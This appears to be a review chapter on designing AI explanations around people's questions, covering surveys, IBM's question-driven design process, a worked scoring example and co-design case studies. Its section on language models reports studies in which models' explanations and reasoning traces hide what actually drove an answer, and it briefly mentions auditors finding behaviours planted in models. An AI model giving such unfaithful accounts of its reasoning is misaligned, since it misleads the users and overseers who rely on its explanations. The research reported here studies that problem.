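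Larger surveys partly support the juries. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for each of 20 kinds of AI system to be explainable. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for systems that review parole and 2 for systems that organise pictures. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when a system distributed something scarce, but in those same conditions they put accuracy first if they had to choose between it and explainability.

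This fits the jurors' votes on kidneys but not their votes on recruitment and criminal justice, where the stakes are also high and jobs are scarce. The jurors had five days to discuss where a system's data came from and what its accuracy figure measured. Survey respondents had only a short description, and may have taken "accurate" to mean that the decision was right. If so, the two results are compatible, and people will give up an explanation for accuracy only if they believe the system is accurate.

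### What job applicants ask for

Jurors and survey respondents mostly judged decisions about other people, but Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers which hiring system they would prefer to be evaluated by. Each person chose one system from each of eight pairs. The researchers varied six features at random, including who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and whether it gave a "meaningful explanation". Because the features varied independently, they could calculate how much each one changed a system's chance of being chosen.

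An explanation raised that probability by 12.8 percentage points. The chance to have a human review a rejection raised it by 15.6 points, and a human decision by 26 to 29 points, depending on the AI's role. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent raised it by 28.5 points. Job-seekers therefore wanted an explanation, but would not have accepted it in place of a human decision. The effect of an explanation was about the same whether the system made few or many mistakes, which suggests that applicants want explanations for more than catching errors.

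The choices were hypothetical, and Wang and colleagues presented every feature as free of cost. The experiment also cannot show what the explanation should contain, because each respondent had to imagine what "meaningful" meant.

The job-seekers interviewed for *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) wanted a concise assessment of how well they fitted a position, the reasons for any score, and the specific skills they lacked. One of them sometimes suspected, after a vague rejection, that the employer had always meant to hire internally. Explaining how a model weighed this person's CV would not settle that suspicion, which is about the employer's intentions. Many of the questions about the Austrian score were also about intentions.

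In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), blind and low-vision job-seekers described their own experience of what they took to be instant rejections by software, based on standards they could not fully detect or understand. Because they could only infer that a machine had rejected them, people in this position first need to know whether an AI system was involved at all. The nine categories of the IBM bank assume that one was.

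### What people ask and what they pick from a list

In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025) studied a public website that estimates a woman's chance of having a baby over up to six cycles of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). They took four years of unprompted comments from the site's feedback form, kept 31 usable ones from 22 patients, and coded them with the IBM question bank. Apart from display problems, the most common theme was patients wanting to know why the tool had not taken something about them into account. The bank had no category for this.

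One woman with severe endometriosis assumed that her real chances were lower than the estimate because the tool had not asked about it. The developers had data on endometriosis but left it out because it did not significantly predict a birth, and the website did not mention this. Another user pointed out that a question about how long she had been trying to conceive made no sense for a lesbian couple.

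Apart from a general question about data, the IBM categories cover only what a model does with the information it has. Most explanation techniques have the same limit. A feature attribution, for example, cannot assign a weight to something that is not an input. People scored by the Austrian system would have had reason to ask the same question about motivation, debts and housing.

Sivaprasad and colleagues then surveyed 11 people with experience of IVF and found that the results depended on how they gathered the questions. Only one person raised the model's accuracy unprompted, although many expressed doubts about the data or the prediction. When the researchers offered a list of questions, eight people picked one about performance or data. Nobody asked spontaneously how the model reasoned, but six chose that question from the list. The researchers suspect that lay people have such concerns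 but lack the technical words for them. If so, a study that relies on free questions will miss some of people's real needs.

A list of questions can also exaggerate how much people want to know. Kim and colleagues gave 20 users of Merlin, a bird identification app, a questionnaire based on the IBM question bank. For every question, nearly everyone said they either knew the answer or were curious about it. When interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, many said they would read something easily available but would not go looking for it, and one preferred not to "ruin the mystique". Those who would have gone further mostly worked with AI or were unusually keen on birds. Yet all 20 wanted information that would help them use the app better, for instance to decide when to trust an identification or how to take a photo that the app could recognise.

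It is sensible to let people ask their own questions before turning to the list, as Liao and colleagues did with designers and Schmude and colleagues did with affected people. Kim and colleagues add a useful third step, asking what the person would do with the answer. People may also need to ask more questions after hearing the answer. Passengers who watched scenes with a self-driving car in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) valued being able to ask follow-up questions, which a single round of interviews cannot predict.

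People may not benefit from what they ask for. In the IVF survey, participants who trusted the tool more rated their own understanding higher, but those who scored better on questions about its graph tended to rate it lower. The survey had 11 participants, so this is only a hint. Schmude and colleagues cite firmer evidence, an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations but performed better with written ones.

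## Matching explanation techniques to people's questions

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure, developed at IBM, for designing explanations around users' questions. Teams elicit questions, group and rank them, match them to techniques, then design and test in rounds. The researchers created the procedure partly because engineers often know few techniques. One data scientist told them that everyone talks about LIME and SHAP, two popular feature attribution methods. They developed the procedure with 21 designers, data scientists and other practitioners from one company, and followed it through to a design in one project, for a hospital.

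### From 54 questions to four priorities

In 2020 the project team was building a system to predict which patients were at risk of an adverse event, such as an unplanned hospital stay. Doctors and nurses would use it to decide whose care needed attention. The model was a neural network trained mainly on claims to Medicare, an American public health insurance programme.

In the first step, designers interview future users. The designers need a fairly clear description of the system's task, because otherwise each person will imagine a different system and ask about that. They collect users' questions, the reasons for asking them, and users' ideas of a good answer. The hospital team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. The team first discussed how the clinicians currently assessed risk and how an AI system might help, then asked what they would want to know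 about it. The interviews produced 54 questions, between three and twelve per person, and 37 comments on the reasons behind them. The person with twelve questions had long experience of AI systems. One of her questions was what had worked for other patients with the same risk profile.

This step fails if the team cannot reach the right people. In the hospital project, four of the nine clinicians came from the company itself, and the team interviewed no patients, although the predictions were about them. For teams with little access to users, Liao and colleagues suggest the IBM question bank as a checklist, which the team can fill in on its own. This is quick, but it brings back the guessing that the procedure was supposed to replace.

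In the second step, designers sort the questions into categories and rank them, with or without the rest of the team. They separately group people's reasons for asking into requirements, which they later use to judge the design. All nine clinicians had asked why a patient was at risk, six how to lower the risk, five about the training data, and four about performance, and these became the four priorities. The team's five requirements were that the system should help clinicians discover things about a patient that were not obvious, choose practical next steps, decide whether a patient needed more of their time, judge whether a particular prediction was reliable, and feel more confident about using the system.

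Ranking questions by frequency can exclude an important one that only one person thought to ask. Liao and colleagues also suggest a vote that weighs each question's value to users against the effort of answering it, but this favours explanations that are easy to build. Grouping questions by wording can combine different needs. The clinicians' reasons for asking "why" matched four of the five requirements, so a single answer might satisfy one of them and not the others. The fifth requirement is risky, because the unlabelled numbers in Ehsan's robot study also raised people's confidence without improving their understanding.

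### From priorities to a screen

In the third step, designers and engineers take the ranked categories and choose techniques for them. They work from a guide that lists the kinds of answers existing techniques can give:

| Question | Possible answer | Example of a technique or document |
|---|---|---|
| How | The most important features overall, or a simpler substitute model | Decision tree |
| Why | The features that counted most in this case, or similar cases with the same outcome | LIME, SHAP |
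| Why not | What this case would need for the other outcome | Contrastive Explanation Method |
| How to be that | Changes that would alter the prediction | Counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | The range or rule within which the prediction stays the same | Anchors, a method that finds such rules |
| What if | The prediction for a changed input | What-If Tool |
| Performance | Error rates, known limits, uncertainty of each prediction | Model card, a standard summary of a model |
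| Input | Source, size and coverage of the training data | Datasheet |
| Output | What the output means and how to use it | Model card |

To answer "why", the hospital team chose to show each patient's features, ordered by their contribution to the predicted risk. The guide suggested LIME and SHAP, but the engineers used another method because they already had the code from an earlier project. Convenience also influenced about half of the practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues. To show how to lower the risk, the team chose the Contrastive Explanation Method, which finds the features that would alter the prediction most if changed and estimates the size of that effect. The team put facts about the training data in a pop-up window.

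The performance questions were harder to match. For example, the clinicians had asked which groups of patients the system served worse. The engineers doubted that general statements about its limits would be reliable, and instead displayed the model's uncertainty next to each prediction. This is useful, but it doesn't show which groups the system serves worse, because a model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions about a group that is rare in its training data.

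The company had already picked the neural network, which also limited the team to post-hoc techniques. Liao and colleagues note that a team at an earlier stage could let people's questions influence the choice of model, and accept a simpler one even if it performs somewhat worse. They add that the hospital team included several explainability researchers, so other teams would probably find this step harder.

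In the fourth step, designers draw a first version and check it against the requirements, ideally with users, while engineers adjust the techniques. The hospital team's first screen listed the changes that would lower a patient's predicted risk the most. The list included a mood disorder and past emergency visits, which doctors can't change. One clinician had warned about such advice in the interviews ("I can't be like, calling everyone born in July"), and the screen failed the requirement for practical next steps.

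The engineers then stopped the method from suggesting features that nobody can change. The method identified what to change but not how, so the team worked with healthcare experts to link many of the remaining features to advice. "Pneumonia risk" led to information about a vaccine and a link to order it, and "smoking" led to programmes for quitting.

Even the revised screen described only the model, not the vaccine's effect. If vaccinated patients are healthier for other reasons, the model may predict a larger difference in risk than the vaccine causes. The clinicians gave feedback on the design, but the company kept the final system and the last round of research confidential. Nobody compared the team with one that worked without the procedure. The case shows that written requirements can help a team find a bad explanation before it reaches a ward, but it doesn't show that clinicians made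 better decisions.

### A score worked out by hand

An invented example shows how the choice of technique affects what a person learns. Suppose an employment agency scores job-seekers with a small logistic regression. Everyone starts with log-odds of 0.2. A vocational qualification adds 0.5, being out of work for over a year subtracts 0.7, and being 50 or older subtracts 0.4. The agency converts the total *s* into a score with 1/(1 + e^(−s)), as the Austrian model did, and offers training to people who score at least 0.55. A qualified electrician aged 53 has been out of work for 14 months. Her total is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.7 − 0.4 = −0.4, which gives a score of 0.40.

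If she asks "why?", an attribution gives the three amounts: −0.7 for her time out of work, +0.5 for her qualification and −0.4 for her age. These compare her with someone who has none of the three traits. Many attribution methods compare a person with the average instead. If 80 per cent of the agency's job-seekers are qualified, 30 per cent have been out of work for over a year, and 40 per cent are 50 or older, her qualification counts for only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.1, because most people have one. Her time out of work counts for −0.49 and her age for −0.24. Both lists are correct, but her qualification drops from the second-largest factor to the smallest. An attribution should therefore include the comparison it is based on.

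If she asks "what would change it?", a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would be enough. She needs a score of 0.55, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.2, and her total is 0.6 below that. Removing the deduction for time out of work raises her total to 0.3 and her score to 0.57, which is enough. Removing only the deduction for age raises them to 0 and 0.50, which is not enough. The agency would tell her that she would have qualified for training if she had been out of work for a year or less.

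This is true, but she cannot act on it, because she cannot change her age or her past unemployment. If the agency applied the hospital team's fix and excluded both features, the search would find nothing, because the only feature left to change would be the qualification, which she already has. The agency should then tell her plainly that nothing she could do now would have changed the result. She could still check its records. If the agency had overlooked a temporary job last winter, correcting that mistake would raise her score to 0.57.

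The attribution also shows that her age lowered her score, while the counterfactual leaves age out because changing it alone would not have changed the outcome. With a cut-off of 0.50, a change of age alone would have been enough, and she might have learned that age counted. Whether she learns this therefore depends on the agency's choice of threshold. The omission is more serious because counterfactuals can be used to challenge decisions legally. The agency can avoid the problem by giving her both explanations.

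### Questions the model cannot answer

She may also ask why the agency scores people at all, who chose 0.55, why age is in the formula, what happens to people below the cut-off, and whether a counsellor can overrule the score. The formula doesn't contain the answers. Like the IVF patients, she may want to know why the score left something out, such as her references or her motivation.

*Why Don't You Do Something About It?* (Mansi and Riedl, 2023) draws on 11 earlier surveys and guides to sort the information in explanations into ten categories, and lists what people could do with each. Almost all of the 11 publications covered reasons for an individual result, the way the model works, comparisons between cases, and fairness. No more than two mentioned the wider consequences of following the system's advice, who was responsible for the system, knowledge from outside it, or its makers' assumptions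 about its users. These neglected categories are often the ones that lead people to act. For example, someone who learns about the consequences can ask for an audit or report a bias.

The matching step can easily lose such questions, because it passes on only those that a technique or a document can answer. A team that wants to keep them has to find someone who can answer each one and record the answer. Recording the answers matters even more if a chatbot handles the questions. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) points out that when a robot uses a language model to answer users from stored logs, the model can draw only on what the robot has recorded, so developers have to know the likely questions before they decide what to log. Similarly, a chatbot at the employment agency could explain why people are scored only if somebody had written down the reason.

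### When the system is a language model

If the agency replaced its formula with a language model that reads CVs, job-seekers would still ask the same questions. The agency could still document its data sources, error rates and purposes, but the other questions would be harder to answer. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) compares a clinic's simple linear score with a chat assistant. Staff can change one factor in the score and work out how the result will change. Open-ended chat lacks the stable structure they need to do this, even when its text is fluent, although tool records or intermediate results that users can edit may restore some of it.

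Someone who wants to know why a language model gave an answer can ask the model or read its reasoning trace. Either explanation is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a demanding standard, under which a faithful explanation must identify all the factors that caused the output and correctly describe how they relate to each other, and the conclusion must depend on the reasoning steps.

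Researchers have often tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, a faithful account would mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. But planted hints are artificial. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that reasoning traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to solve the task, but also that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

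In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models descriptions of people in ordinary cases and asked them to answer a question about each person and explain the answer. The questions included whether a patient had heart disease and whether an employee was likely to leave. A second language model predicted what the first would answer in a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers used the accuracy of these predictions to calculate (accuracy with − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without), the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. A value of 1 means perfect prediction with the explanation, and 0 means the explanation did not help.

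Every model's explanations helped the predicting models, with values between 11 and 37 per cent. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion. However, between about 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and steering it into four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men.

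The explanations also contained less self-knowledge than the headline figures suggest. When Mayne and colleagues replaced an explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the benefit fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from having a plausible reason, whichever model it came from. The predictors were themselves language models, so the experiment does not show how much the explanations would help a counsellor.

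The evidence is worse for the question "what would change it?" Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran seven language models on every possible case in three small datasets, so that they knew where each model's answer would change. They then asked each model to alter a case so that its own answer would be different. The changes nearly always worked but were far larger than necessary. When the task was to make a house seem worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the biggest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time. When asked for the smallest change, the models changed too little, and on the income data the share of changes that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent. A job-seeker might similarly be told that she would have passed with every advantage at once, or that a little more work experience would have been enough when it would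 not.

Larger models may be better at explaining their own decisions through counterfactuals. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The 2025 study found no such link with ability, but it could check whether a change was the smallest possible, which nobody can do for free text. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking a model to name its key reasons first made its edits look more like human reasoning but work less often. A developer who tunes a prompt until the explanations sound right may therefore make them less accurate. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact figures may not apply to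 current ones.

A safer way to answer is to make the change and run the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code that draws a random number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the code returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating agent renamed the two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts, which showed that the names had misled the model. A full investigation cost one to two dollars.

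Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another AI system predict the effects of edits to a prompt better than it could from the conversation alone. But the same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had planted in models.

The employment agency could use the same approach by changing the age on a CV and running the model 30 times on each version. Repeated runs are necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). The "what if" row of the guide therefore still works for language models, as do counterfactuals if someone tests them. Attribution by changing one input at a time also works in principle, but free text can be changed in countless ways, so someone has to decide which changes to try.

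Language models can also present explanations that other software has calculated. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a chat system that builds the matching guide into software, using a written record of what each explanation method is for. The language model interprets the user's question and checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer it, while separate tools calculate the values. The model does not have to explain its own reasoning, though it could still describe a correct value badly.

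### How many design principles have been tested

The hospital's clinicians and the invented job-seeker needed different answers, and explaining a language model takes different techniques from explaining a regression. This supports the conclusion of Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, that human-centred explainable AI is a way of designing systems rather than a type of technique. They reviewed 35 papers from before November 2023, sorted the 330 principles they found into 43 types, and defined the field as "a design process to support users' understanding of an AI system". In their view, understanding comes from people's interaction with the system, and explanations should have one or more of ten qualities, such as being accurate, adaptable, traceable and appropriately simple.

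The definition goes beyond what most of the papers recommend. The largest group, with 137 principles, concerned the content and type of explanations, while the smallest of the four main groups, with 51, concerned the design process. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and see it as a reason for more research on design. Their coding also involves judgement. A second coder, who was not an expert in explainable AI, sorted the principles independently, and agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

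It is unclear how many of the 330 principles have been tested, because Hughes and colleagues recorded where each paper's principles came from but not whether anyone had checked that following them helps. Their figures for each paper add up to 162 principles from papers that drew at least partly on a user study and 168 from literature reviews, existing guidelines or the writers' own ideas. One review supplied 42 of those 168.

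Even a principle from a user study is often untested. If doctors tell interviewers that they want short explanations, "keep explanations short" is a reasonable principle, but it is still a guess about what will help them. Testing it would mean giving short explanations to one group and longer ones to another, then comparing how well both groups did their work. The principles can also conflict. Four of them are to avoid giving people too much information, while ten are to combine several explanations. Only a test on a particular task can show how much information to give, and Hughes and colleagues say that methods for measuring qualities such as simplicity still have to be developed.

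Tests of whole interfaces are more common, but many are done without first studying what people need. Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, reviewed 53 papers that each included at least one study with people. About 85 per cent had people evaluate the system, 28 per cent studied people's needs beforehand, and 17 per cent (nine papers) did both. Roughly two thirds of the papers tested explanations on people without first finding out what they wanted to know.

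## Designing explanations together with the people who will use them

The clinicians in the hospital project supplied questions and commented on screens that designers had drawn. In co-design, designers and participants make the proposals together, in a single session or over a whole project. The main reason to do this is that many people who cannot describe a good explanation in an interview can improve a sketch of one. But co-design takes more time than an interview, and participants may ask for an explanation that would not be true of the model.

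Researchers usually begin co-design by recruiting people who already do the work the system will support. These people are often busy, so researchers tend to go through an employer or a university. They then explain what the system predicts and displays, and which kinds of explanation are possible. Participants do not seem to need to know how the model calculates, but someone who has never used the system will struggle to say what it lacks. Participants then make prototypes or alter prepared ones, usually on paper, compare them, and discard what they would not use. Designers turn the rest into a specification, and engineers work out whether the model can supply the content. Several published projects stopped before the engineering step.

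### A day with Estonian employment consultants

Since 2020, Estonia's unemployment insurance fund has used OTT, a system much like the abandoned Austrian score. It predicts whether an unemployed person will find work within 180 days and lists the factors that raised or lowered the chance. The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, so nobody can follow the calculation by hand.

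*Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-day workshop at the University of Tartu with five users of OTT. Two were employment consultants, who use OTT to distribute case managers' time, and three were case managers, who use it when advising clients. All five came from the same department and received 400 euros each. Five researchers also took part. One led the day, two worked with the small groups, one took notes and one helped with translation. Weitz and colleagues thought they needed as many researchers as participants because the participants had to explain complicated procedures and sensitive data while learning an unfamiliar way of working.

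In the morning, each group invented a typical colleague, wrote out her working day, with its six to eight client meetings, and marked where things went wrong. The researchers noted the questions participants wanted to ask OTT and sorted them using the IBM question bank. Half of the questions were about why a client had received a particular prediction. The participants trusted OTT because its predictions usually matched their judgement and because they trusted its developers, but they rarely mentioned the predictions to clients. One said that a prediction she couldn't explain "won't make a good impression on my client".

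In the afternoon, each group chose one problem to solve, and both chose to work on the fact that users did not know how to interpret what OTT showed them. Each group drew a new version of the screen on paper, presented it to the other group and revised it. In both designs, clicking on a factor opened a pop-up with a written explanation and a suggestion for the client. The participants wanted text partly because their software was already full of graphics. "I'm glad when I can just read some text," one of them said. They also wanted to be able to copy the text into a client's action plan, ideally with one click.

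They also wrote sample explanations. One was that, statistically, having no driving licence lowers the chances of finding a job in a rural area. Another was that a rural client without a licence will find it harder to get a job because fewer workplaces are within reach. The second gives a cause, which is more useful in a conversation and probably true, but a random forest learns only statistical patterns like the first. The suggestion to get a licence also assumes this cause. An engineer who built the pop-up would therefore need labour market experts to supply or check such causal explanations, and should not present them as the model's reasons.

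Weitz and colleagues noticed that participants often lacked words for what bothered them, so the researchers offered terms such as "fairness" and "control". This prompted discussion, but it also meant the researchers chose some of the topics. The participants had little to say about fairness, since they decided for themselves how to use OTT. Clients might have seen this differently, but none attended. OTT's developers were also absent, and when the paper was published nobody had assessed whether the pop-ups were feasible.

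At the end, one participant said she would probably use OTT more. She had spent a day learning what it was for, so her change of mind may have come more from the teaching than from the design.

### Explanations made from cards

*The AI-DEC* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2024) presents a method that takes about an hour, which asks less of working people than a full day. Participants assemble explanations from a deck of cards, whose four groups come from a theory of how manufacturers communicate with the firms that distribute their goods. Seven cards cover content, such as counterfactuals, examples or expert endorsement, and seven cover form, such as lists, diagrams or metaphors. Three cover timing, and three determine whether information flows one way, both ways or among several people. Each group also has a blank card for participants' own ideas.

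The researchers recruited 16 workers in the United States who had used a decision-support system at work for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banking and five worked in management. The management group included two crew members at a multinational chain whose shifts were set by software. Each worker met one researcher in person and received $50. They first picked the five most important kinds of question from the IBM question bank, then laid out cards to answer them and described how the explanation would fit into their working day.

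A radiologist made two versions of the same explanation, because colleagues with different experience would need different things:

| | For experts | For trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Alternative possibilities, metrics, rankings | Causes, metrics, examples |
| Form | List | Lists, diagrams, everyday language |
| Timing | On demand | After each output |
| Direction | One-way | Two-way, so that trainees can ask questions |

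The doctors, who kept the final decision, mostly designed explanations to help them work better, for instance by catching the system's errors. The management workers, for whom software made the decisions, mostly wanted more control. One crew member designed an explanation that would ask for a worker's help when the scheduling system was uncertain. An explanation alone cannot give workers this control, since the employer would also have to let them change the schedule. A banker new to the job wanted to see how senior colleagues had handled similar cases, because "it is often uncomfortable to ask my manager every time". The firewall analysts had asked for much the same thing.

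Ten of the 16 designed explanations to help them plan their next step. A loan officer wanted to test changes, for example whether a customer could borrow more. Engineers can meet this request truthfully because the underwriting system makes the decision, so running it again with a larger loan shows what it would decide. OTT only forecasts what will happen in the labour market. Running it again with a driving licence added to the client's details shows how the forecast would change, but the client's real chances may not change.

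The cards don't make this distinction. A worker can lay out the "causation" card for a system that has no information about causes, and no engineer was present to point this out. Five workers suggested using the deck with engineers in future. Four expected designing for an unfamiliar system to be difficult, and some of them proposed first giving participants a short list of its abilities and limits.

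Lee and colleagues conclude that the deck was effective in supporting the workers, many of whom said it helped them turn vague preferences into a design. The workers said this to the researcher who had just run their session, which may have made their feedback more favourable. Nobody held the same conversation without cards, so it is unclear how much the deck contributed, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs such comparisons.

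### A forecast that pulp operators can adjust

A project at a paper mill went through several rounds of design. The mill uses the Kraft process, which turns wood into pulp by removing lignin, the substance that binds the fibres. Control room operators try to keep the amount of lignin left in the pulp, known as the Kappa, at the right level, which is difficult because an adjustment can take hours to have an effect. An AI model forecasts the Kappa 90 minutes ahead. Its developers had little labelled data to train it with, so they wanted operators to correct it. The operators had already used an explainable interface with a feedback feature, but it had failed.

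For *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) first interviewed five operators in the control room for 30 to 40 minutes each. They asked about the work, how colleagues give each other feedback, and the failed interface. The operators wanted brief, direct exchanges with the system and evidence that it used their input.

The researchers then held three workshops, each with two operators and two designers. They showed how the interface explained its forecast and asked how the operators would like to communicate back. They handed out printed designs only after this discussion, and the operators could alter, add to or discard them. One operator objected to a design that asked them to rate the forecasts, saying, "This type of feedback is only useful for the AI."

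The first pair came up with a better idea, which the other two pairs also liked. An operator would drag a planned action, such as a change in the H-factor (a measure that combines cooking time and temperature), or an outside influence, such as moisture in the wood chips, onto the forecast, which would then recalculate. This would show the operator what might happen and give the developers labelled data without their having to ask for it.

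In the workshops, the operators also turned down a competitive scoreboard. "We are all working towards the same goal," one said. The researchers had included the scoreboard because published research recommended it, and because games and points had encouraged people to use new technology elsewhere.

In the last phase, three operators who had not seen the design before each spent about 45 minutes in their control room trying a clickable mock-up and talking through what they were doing. They liked the adjustable forecast ("today we guess a lot") and doubted that points would help. Twelve operators took part in total, and two must have attended both the interviews and the workshops.

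The mock-up could not show whether the recalculated forecasts would be right, and they may be wrong because the model learned from records of a process that operators were constantly correcting. If operators usually raise the H-factor when the Kappa is too high, the model may associate a raised H-factor with a high Kappa, although the adjustment lowers it. An operator who tested the adjustment on the graph could then get misleading advice. The feature that the operators liked best therefore depends on the technical details of the models, which Hashmati and colleagues left to future research.

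### A robot on a geriatric ward

People sometimes discover what they need only by trying a system at work. Gebellí, Ros and colleagues argue in *Co-designing Explainable Robots* that designers should settle how a robot makes itself understood before engineers develop its autonomous behaviour. They tried this in the geriatric unit of an intermediate care centre. After talking to managers, a geriatrician and nursing staff, they brought in a simple robot and a phone app. Researchers steered the robot by remote control for four hours a day on seven days, covering morning, afternoon and night shifts.

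The robot carried items, connected staff and patients by video, inspected rooms and patrolled for dangers. The staff had expected deliveries to be useful, but when they tried them, they found that most patients could not reach the robot to take anything from it and that bringing the items themselves was quicker. At a workshop after the trial, they acted out promising situations and chose patrolling. The robot would check rooms and send an alarm to the nurses' phones if, for example, it detected a patient on the floor.

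The researchers then listed 37 situations in which the nurses might not understand the robot. For each, they recorded a likely question and two scores from 0 to 5, one for how often the situation would occur and one for how serious the misunderstanding would be. They used the average of the two scores to decide which situations to test first. In one situation, which scored 3 on both scales, the robot mistakes a person sitting in a chair for someone who has fallen and raises an alarm. The planned remedies were training on the robot's limits, an insistent sound, and a picture on the phone with the reason for the alarm and a coloured confidence scale.

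The average saves busy nurses' time, but it can hide dangerous cases. Suppose the robot overlooks a fallen patient, and the nurses take its silence to mean that all is well. If this is rare (1) but very serious (5), the average is 3, the same as for the false alarm. Gebellí and colleagues mention taking the higher of the two scores instead, which would give 5 and rank the missed fall well above the false alarm.

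The nurses tried the revised prototype and found the picture useful for deciding whether an alarm was real. They asked for the location in the notification, for the robot to stay at the spot with its lights flashing, and for a different sound for each kind of alarm. The researchers changed the interface until the nurses approved it. Engineers were still steering the robot, so the nurses' approval is weak evidence of how they would cope with an autonomous robot's errors. The researchers also left patients out of the list, although patients would surely have questions about a robot that enters their rooms at night.

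Managers wanted explanations after the event so they could trace incidents, while nurses cared more about good performance. Optional explanations might suit both groups. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a similar robot in a rehabilitation unit that sends its alerts to all staff phones and offers explanations only to those who want them.

Some projects use the word "co-design" for work by experts alone. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) examined a tool from Seoul National University for people at risk of type 2 diabetes. It takes a polygenic risk score, which adds up many small genetic effects, and shows which genes contributed most. Three groups of specialists, in ethics and law, medicine, and technology, reviewed the early design. They found that the design did not specify which medical decisions the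 score should support, that doctors and patients would need separate explanations, and that the score might be unreliable for people without East Asian ancestry.

Such a review is valuable because nurses or patients trying out a screen would probably not have noticed the problem with ancestry. But Beuthan and colleagues themselves define co-design as engaging end-users, and they acknowledge that nobody had tested the explanations in practice or collected user feedback.

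### Participants who changed the system itself

Participants can also change what a system does or what equipment it needs. Elmqvist and colleagues describe several such projects to argue for participatory design. At least one co-author knew each project well, so the cases show what can happen but not how often it does.

The first project concerns Wikipedia, where readers rarely see millions of articles because no other articles link to them. Wikinsert, a browser extension, colours the sentences of an existing article by how suitable they are for adding a link to another topic. In discussions with editors, the developers decided that the tool should suggest places for links rather than insert them itself. This matched the existing policy of the foundation behind Wikipedia to put humans first. Five editors who tested the tool said it shortened their search, and they understood it well enough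 to use it without knowing the algorithm. All five had previously worked on AI for Wikipedia, so newer editors might find the colours harder to interpret.

In the second project, a startup offered farmers very local weather forecasts. It held workshops on prototypes of its weather stations and app, and put a local farmer on its advisory board. The company's maps showed probabilities and were more accurate than the usual ones, but farmers were used to weather maps with sharp edges. According to the case study, they might conclude that "this looks different, it's probably worse". The company redesigned the maps as a compromise between the familiar look and the model's output.

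Farmers may be more willing to use such a map, but sharper edges can make a forecast look more certain than it is, which matters to a farmer deciding where to send a rented combine harvester. Elmqvist and colleagues call the new maps an improvement but report no test of whether farmers read them correctly. The company could have shown both versions to farmers and asked how likely rain was in a particular field.

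The third project took place at the LEGO Group, where quality assurance workers measure bricks to detect production errors. Researchers visited the workplace, held workshops and demonstrated several ways of showing workers where to measure, including augmented reality glasses, which overlay images on the wearer's view. The workers rejected the glasses and suggested ordinary computer displays instead. After further experiments, the team built a display into the table surface. A camera recognises the brick on the table and how it is lying, and arrows show where to measure it. Rejecting the glasses also made the engineers' work easier, because the model was much worse at recognising a brick in someone's hand than one lying still.

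In the workshops, the researchers also learned that many errors came from nearly symmetrical bricks, so they generated many artificial training images of these. The workers influenced what the model learned, but the researchers alone chose the AI methods. Elmqvist and colleagues report that workers had less need to consult manuals and supervisors, but nobody followed the system's use over a longer period.

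### Cost, transfer and testing

The four projects with consultants, card users, operators and nurses took different amounts of effort and ended at different stages:

| Project | Time with participants | What existed at the end | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian workshop | One day with 5 people | Two paper prototypes | The same 5 people |
| AI-DEC | About an hour with each of 16 people | Card layouts | The same 16 people |
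| Pulp mill | Interviews, workshops and evaluations with 12 people | A clickable mock-up | 3 operators new to the design |
| Geriatric ward | 28 hours of trials, a workshop and further tests | A phone app and a robot under remote control | Ward staff |

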